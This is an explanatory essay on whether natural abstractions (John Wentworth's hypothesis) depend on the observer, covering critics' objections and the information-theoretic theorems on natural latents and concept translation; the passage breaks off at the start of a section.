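# Whether natural abstractions depend on the observer's scale, interests and available data

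## What natural abstractions are, and the objection that they depend on the observer

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a limited number of good abstractions (such as temperature, tree, and the speed of a gear), that most everyday human concepts are among them, and that very different minds will converge on them. John Wentworth has been developing the idea since about 2020. He is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want.

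Critics reply that a summary is only good for some observer, meaning any system that takes in data about the world and predicts or acts, whether a person, an animal or an AI. Observers differ in their size, speed, senses, data and the questions they want answered, so the critics argue that different summaries of the same world may be natural for different observers. This dispute matters because people have some chance of reading an AI's internal concepts, and of pointing the system at a goal they can state, if those concepts are roughly human ones. Otherwise, people may look inside the system and find nothing they recognise.

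### Three numbers for a box of gas

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. A complete description of the air, which physicists call a microstate, gives three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will hold needs only the air's pressure, volume and temperature. An enormous number of microstates share the same three values. Physicists call a group of microstates that a description treats as the same a macrostate.

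Three numbers can stand in for so many because of chaos. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, argues this using a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Even if someone measures every ball almost perfectly, the small remaining error grows at each collision, because a slightly different angle of impact sends a ball off in a rather different direction. Before long the error is as large as the box. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box do not change, so anyone predicting the state of the box some time after measuring it can use those three quantities and practically nothing else.

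Most summaries are much less useful than this. The average height of all the air molecules whose speed in metres per second begins with a 7 is well defined, but it helps with almost nothing. Still, other systems have good summaries too. A gear is made of vibrating atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the gearbox will do. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of an AI research podcast, Wentworth holds up a water bottle and says that six numbers specify its position and orientation. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that he would also need to know whether the lid is open, which adds a few more numbers.

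### The hypothesis and its parts

Few people dispute that the world permits summaries of this kind, but the hypothesis goes further. In a 2021 post, Wentworth splits it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that matters "far away". Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries". Wentworth hopes to settle part of the convergence claim by proving theorems and leaves the other two claims to experiment.

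Part of the appeal of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that it could explain how children learn words from so few examples. A baby can learn the word "apple" after seeing an apple and hearing its name once or twice. Yet by Wentworth's rough count, in the AXRP interview, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must already have some idea of which groupings are likely to have a word. If nature contains only a few good groupings, that would explain it. This is a strong argument against the blank slate but a weaker one for the hypothesis, because the baby's prior idea might instead come from the kind of brain it shares with its parents, which is the alternative the critics have in mind.

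In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate the claim about minds from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, their name for the mathematics that is supposed to describe that claim. They then divide the claim about minds into four claims.

The weakest of the four claims is that minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. One mind may track a gear's angular position and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it.

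The set is also roughly discrete. In principle, a mind could track a single blended quantity, ω^α · T^β, instead of the rotation speed ω and the temperature T. Varying the exponents α and β gives a continuum of such blends, each keeping slightly different information. The claim is that minds use ω and T themselves rather than the blends, allowing for some fuzziness at the boundaries.

Another claim is that general minds can learn the whole set of natural abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept from very few examples on a first winter trip. Chan, Lang and Jenner add the caveat that a larger mind may track things in more detail than a human brain can handle.

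Finally, humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. The hypothesis does not require that they use all of them, and there may be many that no human has used yet.

Wentworth's answer to the objection that abstractions depend on the observer relies heavily on abstractions being discrete. In the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he grants that an alien who observes Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of a tree. But he denies that any alien has a concept arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different from it. On this view, an observer's values affect which of the available concepts it uses, but not which concepts are available. One commenter objected that the best palette of 100 colours for a picture of a dog presumably shifts a little with every change in the picture, and asked why concepts wouldn't also shift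 a little with every change in a system's values, algorithms, training or senses. Wentworth answered with a scatter of points in six clumps. Different algorithms may find six clusters, two rows or three columns, and they will disagree slightly about the borders, but they will not find a continuum of answers in between. The example shows clearly what discreteness would look like, but it isn't much evidence that the world is discrete in this way, since whoever drew the points chose to put them in clumps.

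### Temperature as a latent variable

The mathematics needs a few ideas from information theory. The entropy of a quantity measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Say that somebody has set the air in a sealed box to one of eight temperatures, each equally likely. The entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which. Mutual information is the amount by which the entropy of one quantity falls when the observer learns another:

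I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

With good thermometers in the left and right halves of the box, each reading determines the other, so their mutual information is the full 3 bits.

A latent variable is a quantity in an observer's model that the observer does not see directly but that explains what the observer does see. Here, temperature is a latent variable that explains why the two thermometers agree. A latent variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions, exactly or approximately.

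One is mediation. The parts of the system, X₁ to Xₙ, must be independent of one another once the latent variable Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

If an observer doesn't know the temperature of a box of gas, fast molecules in the left half are a reason to expect fast molecules in the right half. Once the observer knows that the box is at 300 kelvin, studying the left half further doesn't help predict what the molecules in the right half are doing.

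The other condition, redundancy, requires that the observer be able to work out the latent variable from any single part, so that H(Λ | Xᵢ) is close to zero for every i. How closely temperature meets this condition depends on the size of the parts. In a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and an estimate from N of them has a typical error of about 0.82/√N of the true value. A speck of air a thirtieth of a millimetre across holds about a trillion molecules, so the error is below one part in a million. With a single molecule, the error is 82 percent. Temperature is therefore a nearly perfect natural latent if the parts are specks of air, but a very poor one if they are molecules. The position of one particular molecule fails the condition at both scales, because the observer can't work it out from the air elsewhere in the box.

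Natural latents matter to the hypothesis because a theorem gives conditions under which one observer's latent variables translate into another's. But every probability in these formulas belongs to some observer's model of a system that the observer has already divided into parts, and critics object to roughly this dependence on the observer.

### The objection

In February 2024 the researcher Martín Soto published a conversation with Wentworth. Soto had begun by asking whether anyone had written up the idea that natural abstractions depend on goals, and nobody had. Pressure, for example, might be a useful concept for people because they are large objects who care about large objects. After some argument about what an observer of a gas can choose to track, Soto arrived at a version that put more emphasis on the senses. In this version, an observer's sense organs let it distinguish only certain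 macrostates, and its limited computing power makes it discard some of what it can distinguish. An abstraction is natural if it keeps nearly all the information in that original set of macrostates, or nearly all the information relevant to what the observer wants to know. An observer with different sense organs starts from a different set, so it may end up with different abstractions.

Wentworth agreed with all of this but did not think it was a problem for his plans. He expects any dangerous AI to be a general intelligence that can learn whatever abstraction it turns out to need, as he thinks people can. By the end, Soto was mostly inclined to agree, and thought the open question was how much convergence there is.

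Alfred Harwood came at the matter from the other side that November. Suppose two systems turn out not to share an abstraction. When would that count against the hypothesis? Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes through cases in which a defender would shrug the mismatch off, and draws from each a condition that two systems have to meet before anybody expects them to converge:

- **Similar senses.** A system with a colour camera forms a concept of blue. An identical system with a black-and-white camera does not.
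- **Similar environments.** An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people live cut off from the rest of the world, has no concept of a laptop computer.
- **Similar constraints and selection pressures.** A tarantula could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history, and even win the presidency in a landslide, without acquiring a good concept of Bulgaria. It hasn't got the brain for it. At the other extreme, a system with unlimited memory need not summarise anything.
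- **Similar goals.** Mice presumably have a concept of the vibrations that a cat makes as it comes up from behind, and honeybees have one of the dance that means nectar 40 metres away. People have no use for either. (Because bees also differ from people in senses and brains, Harwood adds a small pixel game whose two players differ only in how they score.)

Harwood argues that including all four in the hypothesis brings it dangerously close to the claim that systems will share abstractions if they are the same in every respect.

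In his reply under the post, Wentworth accepts only one of the four conditions without reservation, the shared environment. He thinks different senses only raise the level of ability that convergence requires. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He rejects the conditions on constraints and goals, because if capable systems that differed in both failed to converge, that would be one of the most canonical ways for the hypothesis to be false. The hypothesis is therefore not trivial, but it does gain a different condition: the environment and the goals must reward general-purpose ability, and the system must actually achieve it. Bees and tarantulas are then no longer counterexamples, but they are also much less useful as tests. Wentworth still predicts that such limited minds will use some subset of a discrete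 set of abstractions, never a continuum.

A 2026 essay by Margot Stakenborg, who trained in theoretical physics, chemistry and the philosophy of physics, broadens the objection. It also criticizes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a close relative of Wentworth's idea, which holds that neural networks converge on a single statistical model of reality as they grow. Stakenborg accepts the mathematics of natural latents and agrees that present AI systems converge, but disputes what they converge on, because they all learn from photographs and text that people produced, about things of roughly human size, using instruments designed around human senses. Stakenborg also argues that physics does not remove the dependence on the observer, even in the case of the gas, because somebody has to choose how to group microstates into macrostates (coarse-graining) and the molecules do not determine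 that choice.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later post on the forum LessWrong (May 2026), takes a milder position based on an analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water without wasting energy. But the shape also depends on having a spine, which is why squid and octopuses hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. Likewise, learners may arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and might stop agreeing if either changed. The post sorts those surroundings into layers. All observers share physics, and some also share a scale (around a metre, a second and a kilogram), a kind of sensor, or training on human text. Aliens should therefore have arithmetic whatever they are like, something like "container"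 and "liquid" if they live at a scale similar to ours, and "apple" and "money" only if they study Earth.

One commenter questioned how far this differs from the original hypothesis. If the relevant pressures are to predict well and to save time and memory, nearly every mind is under them, so saying that minds converge under shared pressures amounts to saying that minds converge. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic and solid bodies, but much less so for "money", where the learner also needs the right surroundings.

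### Using, acquiring, and whether there is a fact

These authors do not all deny the same thing, though the word "natural" can obscure the differences. Someone might hold that observers use different abstractions, that they cannot acquire each other's, or that there is no fact, apart from an observer, about which abstractions are natural.

Everybody accepts the claim about use, which is that the abstractions an observer uses depend on the observer. Wentworth's own example is a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator that never needs the idea of snow. Most of Harwood's cases, including the two cameras, establish only this claim.

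The claim about acquisition is much stronger, and the honeybees count against it, since humans did eventually work out what the dance means. Harwood anticipates this, replying that it took years of study by people dedicated to understanding bees, and that if defenders mean this by convergence, they should stop calling it natural. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it concedes that acquisition is possible. Acquisition does fail with the tarantula, because it lacks the necessary brain. Anyone who hopes to read an AI's concepts needs to know whether acquisition could fail in the same way between an AI and a human. Soto expects that it mostly won't. Of the critics, Stakenborg comes closest to saying that it could. The essay suggests that a model that learned only from quantum-mechanical simulations might form representations that are incommensurable with everyday categories of objects,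 but it offers no example of such a model.

The critics disagree about whether there is an observer-independent fact about which abstractions are natural. Stakenborg takes the firmest position, holding that the natural representations are the ones that fit the scale and manner in which an observer interacts with the world. Soto defends the more limited claim that a summary is natural relative to what an observer can distinguish. Once that is fixed, Soto treats which summary is best as an ordinary question with an answer, and would attribute any agreement among all sufficiently capable observers to physics and mathematics. Harwood's position is less clear. The post opens with the thesis that convergence is almost entirely due to similarities between the systems and owes almost nothing to the world's being "naturally abstractable", which seems to deny that there is such a fact. Yet one way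 forward it later offers is an objective set of abstractions that minds need not use. For example, general relativity may be the correct account of gravity even though many agents will never care about gravity or manage the mathematics. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* does not deny that there is such a fact, and argues only that agreement among similar learners does not prove it. Wentworth thinks there is such a fact, and uses discreteness to reconcile it with differences in which abstractions observers use.

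This makes the evidence hard to interpret. If two neural networks both have a concept of "dog", that is evidence that they use the same abstraction, but if both learned from the same internet, the result is also consistent with Stakenborg's objection. A network with a concept that nobody recognises would not refute Wentworth's view unless people still could not learn the concept after studying it.

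## How "far away" is defined, and who chooses the distance

To claim that some abstractions are natural for every observer, Wentworth needs a definition that doesn't depend on what a particular observer wants to know. He has tried several since 2019. Each leaves the observer less to choose than the one before, but critics argue that even the latest leaves the observer an important choice.

### From questions to distance

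The earliest version, in *What is Abstraction?* (2019), leaves nearly everything to the observer. It starts with a detailed model of a system, such as the position of every molecule in a gas, and a class of queries, which are questions about the system that one can use the model to answer with probabilities. One query about the gas might be whether the pressure is 12 torr while the volume is one cubic metre and the temperature is 110 kelvin. The abstract model keeps all the information relevant to the queries and discards the rest. A street map of New York is an abstract model of the city for queries such as whether the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park starts along Broadway.

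Wentworth noticed the problem in the same post. Nothing limits the choice of queries, so anyone can take any piece of information about a system and choose as queries the questions it helps to answer. The average height of the air molecules whose speed begins with a 7 is then as valid an abstraction of the air as its temperature. He concedes that, by this standard, anything can be an abstract map of anything. His first repair was to call an abstraction natural if a large set of queries all need roughly the same information. But that requires some way of counting queries, and there are endless questions about the molecules whose speed begins with a 7, such as whether their average height is above 1 metre or above 1.01 metres. Since the queries are in effect an observer's goals, accepting this definition also means accepting most of what the critics argue.

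In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth therefore fixed the queries in advance. They are now all the questions one could ask about things far away. If X is some part of the world, a summary f(X) is a good abstraction of it when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y that is far from X

Anyone who wants to predict something distant does as well with the summary as with the full details. Somebody who types "4+3" at a Python prompt can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because a few microns away the voltages matter only through the numbers they represent. An astronomer working out the sun's path can treat every other star as a point with a mass. The same idea applies to planning. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose which streets to take in San Francisco later, as long as every option reaches the highway by noon.

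*Public Static* (2020), a more polished account that Wentworth wrote a few months later, explains why distance should have this effect. Two things are far apart if many other variables stand between them. Those variables are noisy, and the noise wipes out fine detail, so only a coarse signal gets through. This is an improvement because the noise in a wire doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

Someone still has to decide what counts as near. The definition requires a list of each variable's neighbours, and Wentworth writes that the way of choosing them "may vary by application". They could be the variables closest in space, in time, or in a diagram of causes and effects. In his slides of the same title, hosted by the Topos Institute, he summarises the evidence as showing that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". This is a weaker claim than saying that the summaries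 are low-dimensional however one picks the chunks.

One commenter raised a harder case, the hardware flaw called row hammer. A program that repeatedly reads one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in the next row enough to flip some of its bits. Programmers can normally ignore the charges because the definition lets them average over the likely states of everything nearby, and in those states the charges have no effect beyond their own cells. But the charges matter to an attacker who can bring about an unlikely state in which they affect what appears on the screen. The summary therefore depends on how far away the observer is looking and on what the observer expects to happen in between.

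### The telephone theorem

In 2021, Wentworth turned the argument about noise into the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which children whisper a message down a line. It uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables through which all influence between a system and the rest of the world must pass. A closed layer of air around a hot toaster is roughly a Markov blanket, because heat can't get from the toaster to a thermometer on the kitchen wall without crossing it. The theorem applies to a sequence of such layers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each surrounding the one before. It follows in four steps.

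1. Anything that a layer reveals about M₁ has come through the previous layer. Information can get lost on the way, but no layer can put lost information back. So I(M₁; Mₙ₊₁) is never larger than I(M₁; Mₙ).
2. Mutual information can't go below zero. A quantity that only ever falls, and has a floor, must level off.
3. Once it has levelled off, neighbouring layers hold almost the same information about M₁. An observer who has measured the outer layer learns almost nothing more about M₁ by measuring the inner one too.
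4. The two layers must then support almost the same conclusions. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the probabilities that an observer would give to the possible states of M₁ after seeing Mₙ. Far enough out, fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

This last line describes a conserved quantity, one that an observer can calculate from either layer with practically the same result. In the kitchen example, it is the toaster's temperature. The outer layers are cooler than the inner ones, but the observer can correct for this because the difference is predictable.

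A small calculation shows how the loss of information levels off. Suppose the message in the children's game consists of two bits. The players always pass on one of them correctly, but each player has a 10 percent chance of flipping the other. After one whisper, 1.53 of the original 2 bits of information are left, after five 1.08, and after ten 1.01. From then on the amount barely changes, because almost all that remains is the bit the players always pass on correctly.

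The conservation need not be exact at any step. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on. Every cut has a small random error, so no piece exactly matches the one it was copied from. Yet however long this continues, the average length of all the pieces remains about as good a guide to the original as a single measurement would be, because the errors increasingly cancel as the pieces multiply.

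Chan, Lang and Jenner caution that the theorem doesn't establish that the surviving summary is small. The function fₙ is a conditional probability distribution, which could be as complicated as the system itself, and the theorem also holds for a chain that preserves every detail. If summaries in our world are small, we know that from observation rather than from Wentworth's proof. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many layers, while most useful abstractions work over a limited range. The rotation of a gear, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy.

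The main difficulty for the question of observers is the choice of chain. In the comments on an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth correctly points out that energy is conserved even in parts of the universe that no human will ever see. So once the chain of blankets is settled, what survives along it doesn't depend on the observer. But the same kitchen contains many chains. Instead of layers of air, an observer could use snapshots of the whole sealed room, taken an hour apart. These also form a chain, since the past can affect the future only through the present. The toaster's temperature at breakfast doesn't survive along this chain, because by evening the toaster's heat has merged into the total energy of the room and nobody could work out the earlier temperature. An observer across the room and an observer later in the day therefore get different summaries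 of the same toaster, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

### Redundancy in place of distance

Wentworth meant his next definition, from 2022, to remove this choice by leaving distance out. Information that gets through many layers must be present in every one of them, so he proposed defining abstractions directly as information present in many places.

To find out what is redundant in this sense, one throws parts of the system away and tries to restore them. Take the genomes of a thousand people. Discard one and draw a replacement at random, using the other 999 as a guide. Wherever those all agree, the replacement will agree with them, and wherever a tenth of them carry some mutation, the replacement will have about a 10 percent chance of carrying it. Then discard another genome, and keep going. Wentworth calls this resampling. The redundant information is whatever the final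 collection still reveals about the original one:

redundant information = I(X_start; X_end)

The simplest case is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, either can be restored from the other and the information lasts forever. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, each round of resampling has roughly a 20 percent chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds practically no information about it is left.

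This definition appears to remove the need to choose blankets. If a quantity gets through a chain of blankets that don't overlap, one can calculate it from any single blanket. Resampling a variable in one blanket therefore never destroys the quantity, because the next blanket still determines it and the new value has to fit. Since this holds for every chain, the information that survives resampling should include the summaries from all of them. For a spinning gear, the summary would include the rotation speed however one cut the metal into nested layers.

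Much of this is still a sketch. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out the argument that the surviving information includes every chain's summary, but were not sure it could be made into a proof. Nobody has shown that the surviving information is small for a realistic system. Whether a stick's length counts as an abstraction also depends on which goes to infinity faster, the number of measurements, N, or the number of resampling rounds, T. If each measurement has a typical error of σ, the estimated length drifts by about σ√(2T/N) after T rounds. With a million measurements and a hundred rounds, the drift is about 1 percent of σ, so the length survives. With a hundred measurements and ten thousand rounds, the drift is about 14σ and the length is lost. Wentworth wrote that he dealt with such subtleties mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician would resolve them later.

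Another commenter asked whose probabilities the resampling uses. Discarding and redrawing genomes is a calculation that a person does on paper, not a natural process. The person uses their own beliefs about what is likely, in which case the abstractions depend on that person. Wentworth has described his calculations as taking place in a "God's eye" model, with the observers inside it. That answers the worry about any one person's beliefs, but someone still has to choose the variables to which the model assigns probabilities.

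*The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) removes the need for an infinite limit. In a network where each variable directly affects only its neighbours, resampling spreads influence by at most one link per round. After T rounds, two groups of variables at least 2T links apart can't have been affected by anything in common except the starting state, so they are exactly independent given that state. But the starting state contains a great deal of irrelevant detail, and the plan for condensing it is speculative. One reader objected that the theorem lets people draw the boundaries between groups wherever they like, so different people would get different abstractions. Wentworth replied that the "hope/expectation" was that different boundaries would give approximately the same summary, at least if T is large enough, but he did not claim to have shown this.

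A related step has since failed. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell resampled a latent variable instead of the observed ones. They offered a proof that if the latent variable was approximately redundant, it would remain so after resampling, with at most nine times the error. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. That October, Jeremy Gillen and Harwood, whose criticism of natural abstractions came up earlier, found a counterexample. The proof had scaled all the errors down until a simple approximation seemed to apply. But the approximation works only if the ratio between the two distributions is close to 1, and scaling both down together doesn't change that ratio. Wentworth and Lorell then found cases in which the error grows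 without limit, and put the chance of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at over 80 percent.

The damage now looks smaller than that. By the end of the month, Lorell had proved a similar result for a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), though without a settled reason for preferring that measure. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* (2025) reported that another step was still unproven. It involves a looser form of redundancy, in which one part of a system need only be as good a guide to the latent variable as all the parts together. Harwood and Gillen could not prove that whenever some latent variable meets this looser condition, another meets the strict one almost as well. In the cases they computed, however, the strict version's error was never more than about twice the looser version's.

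### Every version starts from a list of variables

Even if all the proofs eventually go through, every version of the theory starts from a list of variables, X₁ to Xₙ, that someone has already drawn up. The blankets are made of variables, resampling redraws one variable at a time, and a natural latent has to be readable from each part of the system. The current version, in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), begins with two agents who already agree about the probabilities of a given set of observables. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that the choice of list matters because a different list can give different abstractions of the same system.

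Sometimes the choice is only how to group the data. A single roll of a die gives almost no information about whether the die is biased, so if each of a thousand rolls is a separate part, the bias is not redundant. The usual trick, according to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, is to treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another. Each half is then enough to estimate the chance of a six to within about 1.7 percentage points, so the bias counts as redundant. The post's justification is that two or three parts are enough to show that two agents' latent variables match. That is reasonable, but choosing a suitable grouping is easier if one already knows to look for a bias.

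A more serious problem appears when the variables themselves change. Imagine two particles on a line, tied together so that they are usually found near each other. Let their positions X₁ and X₂ be normally distributed, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The mutual information of two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ is

I(X₁; X₂) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

which here comes to about 1.2 bits. Each particle's position says a good deal about the other's, and the obvious abstraction is the rough location of the pair.

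The same particles can also be described by the sum of their positions, S = X₁ + X₂, and the difference, D = X₁ − X₂. If the particles have equal mass, S is twice the position of their centre of mass, and D is the distance between them, with a sign to show which is in front. S and D together determine both positions, so no information is lost. But the covariance of S and D is Var(X₁) − Var(X₂), which is zero because the variances are equal. For normally distributed quantities, zero covariance means independence, so S and D share no redundant information and there is no abstraction under the theory.

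This holds for any set of jointly normal quantities, however many there are, because some rotation of the axes makes them independent. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds such a rotation. Redundancy in such a system therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the probabilities.

It is less clear how much this helps the critics. An observer who uses S and D still knows where the pair is, because S gives its location. The location is now one of the raw variables instead of a summary of several. This observer and one who uses the original variables would have no trouble understanding each other. The example is a strong objection to the claim that the mathematics identifies natural abstractions by itself, but a weaker one to the claim that different minds will end up with concepts they can translate.

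### Does physics choose the variables?

Wentworth replied in the comments under the review that things in our universe directly affect only what is next to them, which "gives a very strong preferred way to 'slice it up'". He argued that the right variables are the states of small patches of space and time, and that it makes no sense to use variables that blend five patches from five distant places. An evolving agent's senses will generally not blend them either, he argued. Observers can still describe the inside of each patch as they like. This is harmless because relabelling X₁ and X₂ separately doesn't change their mutual information, so long as each relabelling can be undone. The mutual information changes only when a new variable mixes the two, as the sum and difference do.

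One of the review's authors was not persuaded. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and the distance of each from it seemed very reasonable to this author, and physicists do it constantly. It is also hard to permit local changes of description while ruling out global ones, because many local changes can add up to a global one. For example, given the positions of a thousand particles of equal mass in a row, we can replace the second position with the sum of the first two, then the third with the sum of that number and the third, and so on. Each step combines only two neighbouring entries, but the final entry is the sum of all thousand positions, which is a thousand times the centre of mass. A rule against mixing distant patches would have to specify which of these steps is not allowed.

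Wentworth's remark about the senses is also a concession, because it makes the preferred division depend partly on how data reach an observer. Not all data arrive patch by patch. For example, each raw measurement in a magnetic resonance scanner combines signals from a whole slice of the body. The scanner's software then converts these measurements into a picture arranged by location, because doctors can use them in that form. This gives Wentworth only some support, since doctors' need for a picture may come from their reliance on sight.

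Locality helps least with everyday concepts. Wentworth explains the concept of a pencil by redundancy. The world contains many pencils, and nearly any of them will show that pencils are made of wood with a graphite core. The variables here are whole pencils, so someone has already divided the world into pencils and everything else, a division that the laws of physics don't supply. One proposal from later discussions of natural latents is to search through possible groups of variables for any that share a non-trivial natural latent. One system might then have several good groupings, corresponding to different levels of organisation. Replacing the analyst's choice of groups with a calculation would be a real gain, but the calculation would still need some basic variables to group.

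Physicists have a similar problem in quantum mechanics and have used the same solution. The wavefunction of a large system can develop into a combination of branches, each of which looks like an ordinary world with definite outcomes. To define the branches precisely, researchers look for facts that are recorded in many separate places, so the answer depends on how they divide the world into places. A physicist who works on this commented under the review that several researchers, himself included, base this division on space. They require the branches to stay the same under any operation within a single patch of space, but not under operations that mix different patches. He called spatial locality about as fundamental as any constraint in physics.

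Two fields arrived at the same remedy separately, which suggests that it isn't just an ad hoc fix for Wentworth's theory. It rules out many strange lists of variables, and any observer made of matter is subject to the same locality. But it leaves open how big a patch should be, and for the box of gas, that choice alone determines whether temperature is a nearly perfect natural latent or a very poor one.

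## What two observers must already share for their concepts to translate

Two observers who agree on a list of variables can still explain those variables in very different ways. One weather forecaster might think in terms of fronts and another in terms of a huge table of past readings, and both might give the same chance of rain tomorrow. Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures. Their 2025 theorem gives conditions that guarantee that one observer's concept has a counterpart in the other's model.

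### The theorem

Call the observers Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be photographs of the same dog from the front and from behind. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ. The theorem assumes that they divide their data into the same two parts, and that their models, Mᴬ and Mᴮ, give the same predictions about those parts:

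P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ)

It also assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables each satisfy mediation in their own models, so that each explains everything the two photographs have in common. Alice's must also satisfy redundancy, H(Λᴬ | X₁) = H(Λᴬ | X₂) = 0, which makes it a natural latent. It follows that H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = 0, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent variable can work out the value of Alice's.

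The proof is short when there is no error.

1. Alice can calculate her latent variable from either photograph, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice. His model therefore also implies that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match, even if he has never thought of calculating them.
3. Once Bob knows the value of his own latent variable, one photograph gives him no further help in predicting the other. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given Λᴮ.
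4. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither can vary. So each value of Bob's latent variable leaves just one possible value for Alice's.

Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob may use any latent variable that satisfies mediation. X₁ itself qualifies, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. For Alice's concept to translate whichever latent Bob uses, it must translate even if he has just memorised the front photograph. She must therefore be able to calculate it from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

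The guarantee holds even for the Bob who memorises a photograph, though he has no concept of a dog, only data from which somebody could work out that there is one. For Alice and Bob to have the same concept, both latent variables must be natural, in which case each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect both to be natural. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it should suit a system that can pass only a little information from one stage of its reasoning to the next. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it should suit a system that must not depend on any single input. This argument is plausible for efficient minds, but it isn't part of the proof.

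Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. If Bob's latent variable falls short of mediation by ε_med bits, and Alice's falls short of redundancy by at most ε_red bits for each observable, then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once Carol knows it. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side, and the actual uncertainty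 is about 0.04 bits. The translation works in only one direction. An observer who thinks in terms of the exact bias can understand one who thinks only "mostly heads", but "mostly heads" doesn't reveal whether the bias is 60 or 90 percent.

### Agreement on predictions

Alice's and Bob's models must agree exactly about X₁ and X₂, but can disagree about everything else. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper noted that the theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this agreement.

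Wentworth and Lorell had already explained why in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a cable carries messages a million bits long. Alice is almost sure that it works, so the output matches the input. Bob is almost sure that it is broken, so the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no relationship between input and output to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is only about 50 bits, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits.

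This may not be a defect. One commenter pointed out that a brief report of a decisive experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it ought to change their concepts drastically. Another suggestion was that people with two incompatible hypotheses keep a separate set of concepts for each, instead of extracting one set from the mixture. Bob would then still have the idea of a message, although he doesn't expect to need it. This reply is persuasive about acquiring concepts. The cable example shows that observers with different beliefs may use different abstractions, but not that either would struggle to understand the other's.

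Alice and Bob can also partly repair the problem by both constructing their latent variables through resampling. They still disagree about which values to expect, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the million-bit messages. Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound of this kind, though it is loose and gets worse as the number of variables grows.

Another theorem, from the 2024 paper *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, applies to an average of several models, such as an analyst's different models of share prices. If "market conditions" is a natural latent of the average, and stays one however the analyst changes the weights, then it is a natural latent of every model in the mix. This condition is strong. If one of the models just returns random prices, "market conditions" will stop being a natural latent of the average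 when weight shifts towards that model. The theorem can therefore be used to test whether several models share a concept, but it gives no reason to expect that they do.

### Agreement on the parts

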